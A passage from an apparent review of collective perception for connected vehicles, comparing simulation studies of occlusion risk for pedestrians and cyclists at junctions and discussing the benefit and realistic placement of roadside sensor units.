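The risk measure uses a wedge-shaped area ahead of each vehicle. Its length is the distance the vehicle travels in a 1.5-second reaction time plus a comfortable braking distance, which is about 54 metres in total at 50 km/h. Each pedestrian or cyclist is surrounded by a circle whose radius is the distance they travel in one second. If the wedge and the circle overlap, the encounter counts as significant. The risk at that moment is the share of significant encounters in which something blocks the view.

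With 25% of vehicles equipped, the upper end of the typical range of risk (the top whisker of a box plot) fell by 88% at the first junction, from 14 to 1.75, and by 40% at the second, from 5 to 3. Sending data to a quarter of vehicles can't remove 88% of the risk for all vehicles, unless that quarter happened to face nearly all of it. The charts may therefore show only vehicles that can receive data, in which case the receive-only formula is the right comparison. By that formula, an 88% reduction with a quarter of vehicles equipped would require about seven viewers, and a 40% reduction about two.

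That difference is consistent with the street layouts, since the first junction has many parked cars that block the view of people but could help detect them if equipped with sensors and radios. Real parked cars would have to keep this equipment running, which would drain their batteries. The simulation also assumed perfect communication, as did the Chinese study.

Wolff and Xhoxhi also measured Maximum Tracking Loss, the longest unbroken time a pedestrian or cyclist goes untracked. Without sharing, it reached about 8 seconds at the first junction and 4 at the second. It fell less than the risk score at low penetration rates, probably because many of the untracked people weren't near a vehicle's path. Unlike RTL, it weights a person standing safely on the pavement the same as one about to step into the road.

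The two studies therefore conflict less than their figures of 25% and 75–90% suggest. The German figure is the upper end of the typical range for pedestrians and cyclists at two junctions, one of them lined with potential viewers, while the Chinese figure is for the worst-affected tenth, including vehicles that receive nothing.

### Places that no vehicle can see

If no vehicle can see a hidden road user, sharing sensor data has no benefit, even when every vehicle has a radio. On the merging lane in Waymo's data, 25% of the worst-decile risk remained with every vehicle connected, because the shape of the road and other traffic hid some vehicles from all the others. At the second junction in Aachen, a tenth of pedestrians and cyclists still went untracked for up to 2.7 seconds.

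A roadside sensor can fill such a gap, and it helps even more when few vehicles are connected. If it always has a view of the hidden area, the chance that the ego vehicle gets the data rises from p(1 − (1 − p)ⁿ) to p. When 6% of vehicles are connected and six vehicles are in a position to see the area, that chance triples from 2% to 6%. If every vehicle could receive warnings, one roadside sensor would cover them all at that spot.

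The unit must also detect the person. The roadside unit in Yang and colleagues' demonstration used only a camera. In their separate field tests, camera-only software detected 84% of pedestrians, and adding lidar raised this to 90%.

Pechinger (2023) studied where roadside stations would help most in *Collective Perception using Roadside ITS Stations* and chose city intersections with hidden cyclists. He connected a real driving computer to simulated traffic and tested three right turns and one left turn. Roadside data resolved major conflicts with cyclists that could otherwise have led to severe accidents. Automated vehicles without roadside support took 19.8% longer to complete their journeys than those with it. Pechinger says tests on real city streets are still needed to confirm the results.

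Many simulations assume these units are more common than they would be on real roads. The platform that Guo and colleagues used places a new one 12 metres ahead of the car every five seconds, and Li and colleagues also tested with a unit 12 metres ahead. A real car would pass a unit only at selected sites, and some of those units may have no sensors. Between sites, a car on a street lined with parked vans would still depend on whichever connected vehicles happened to be there.
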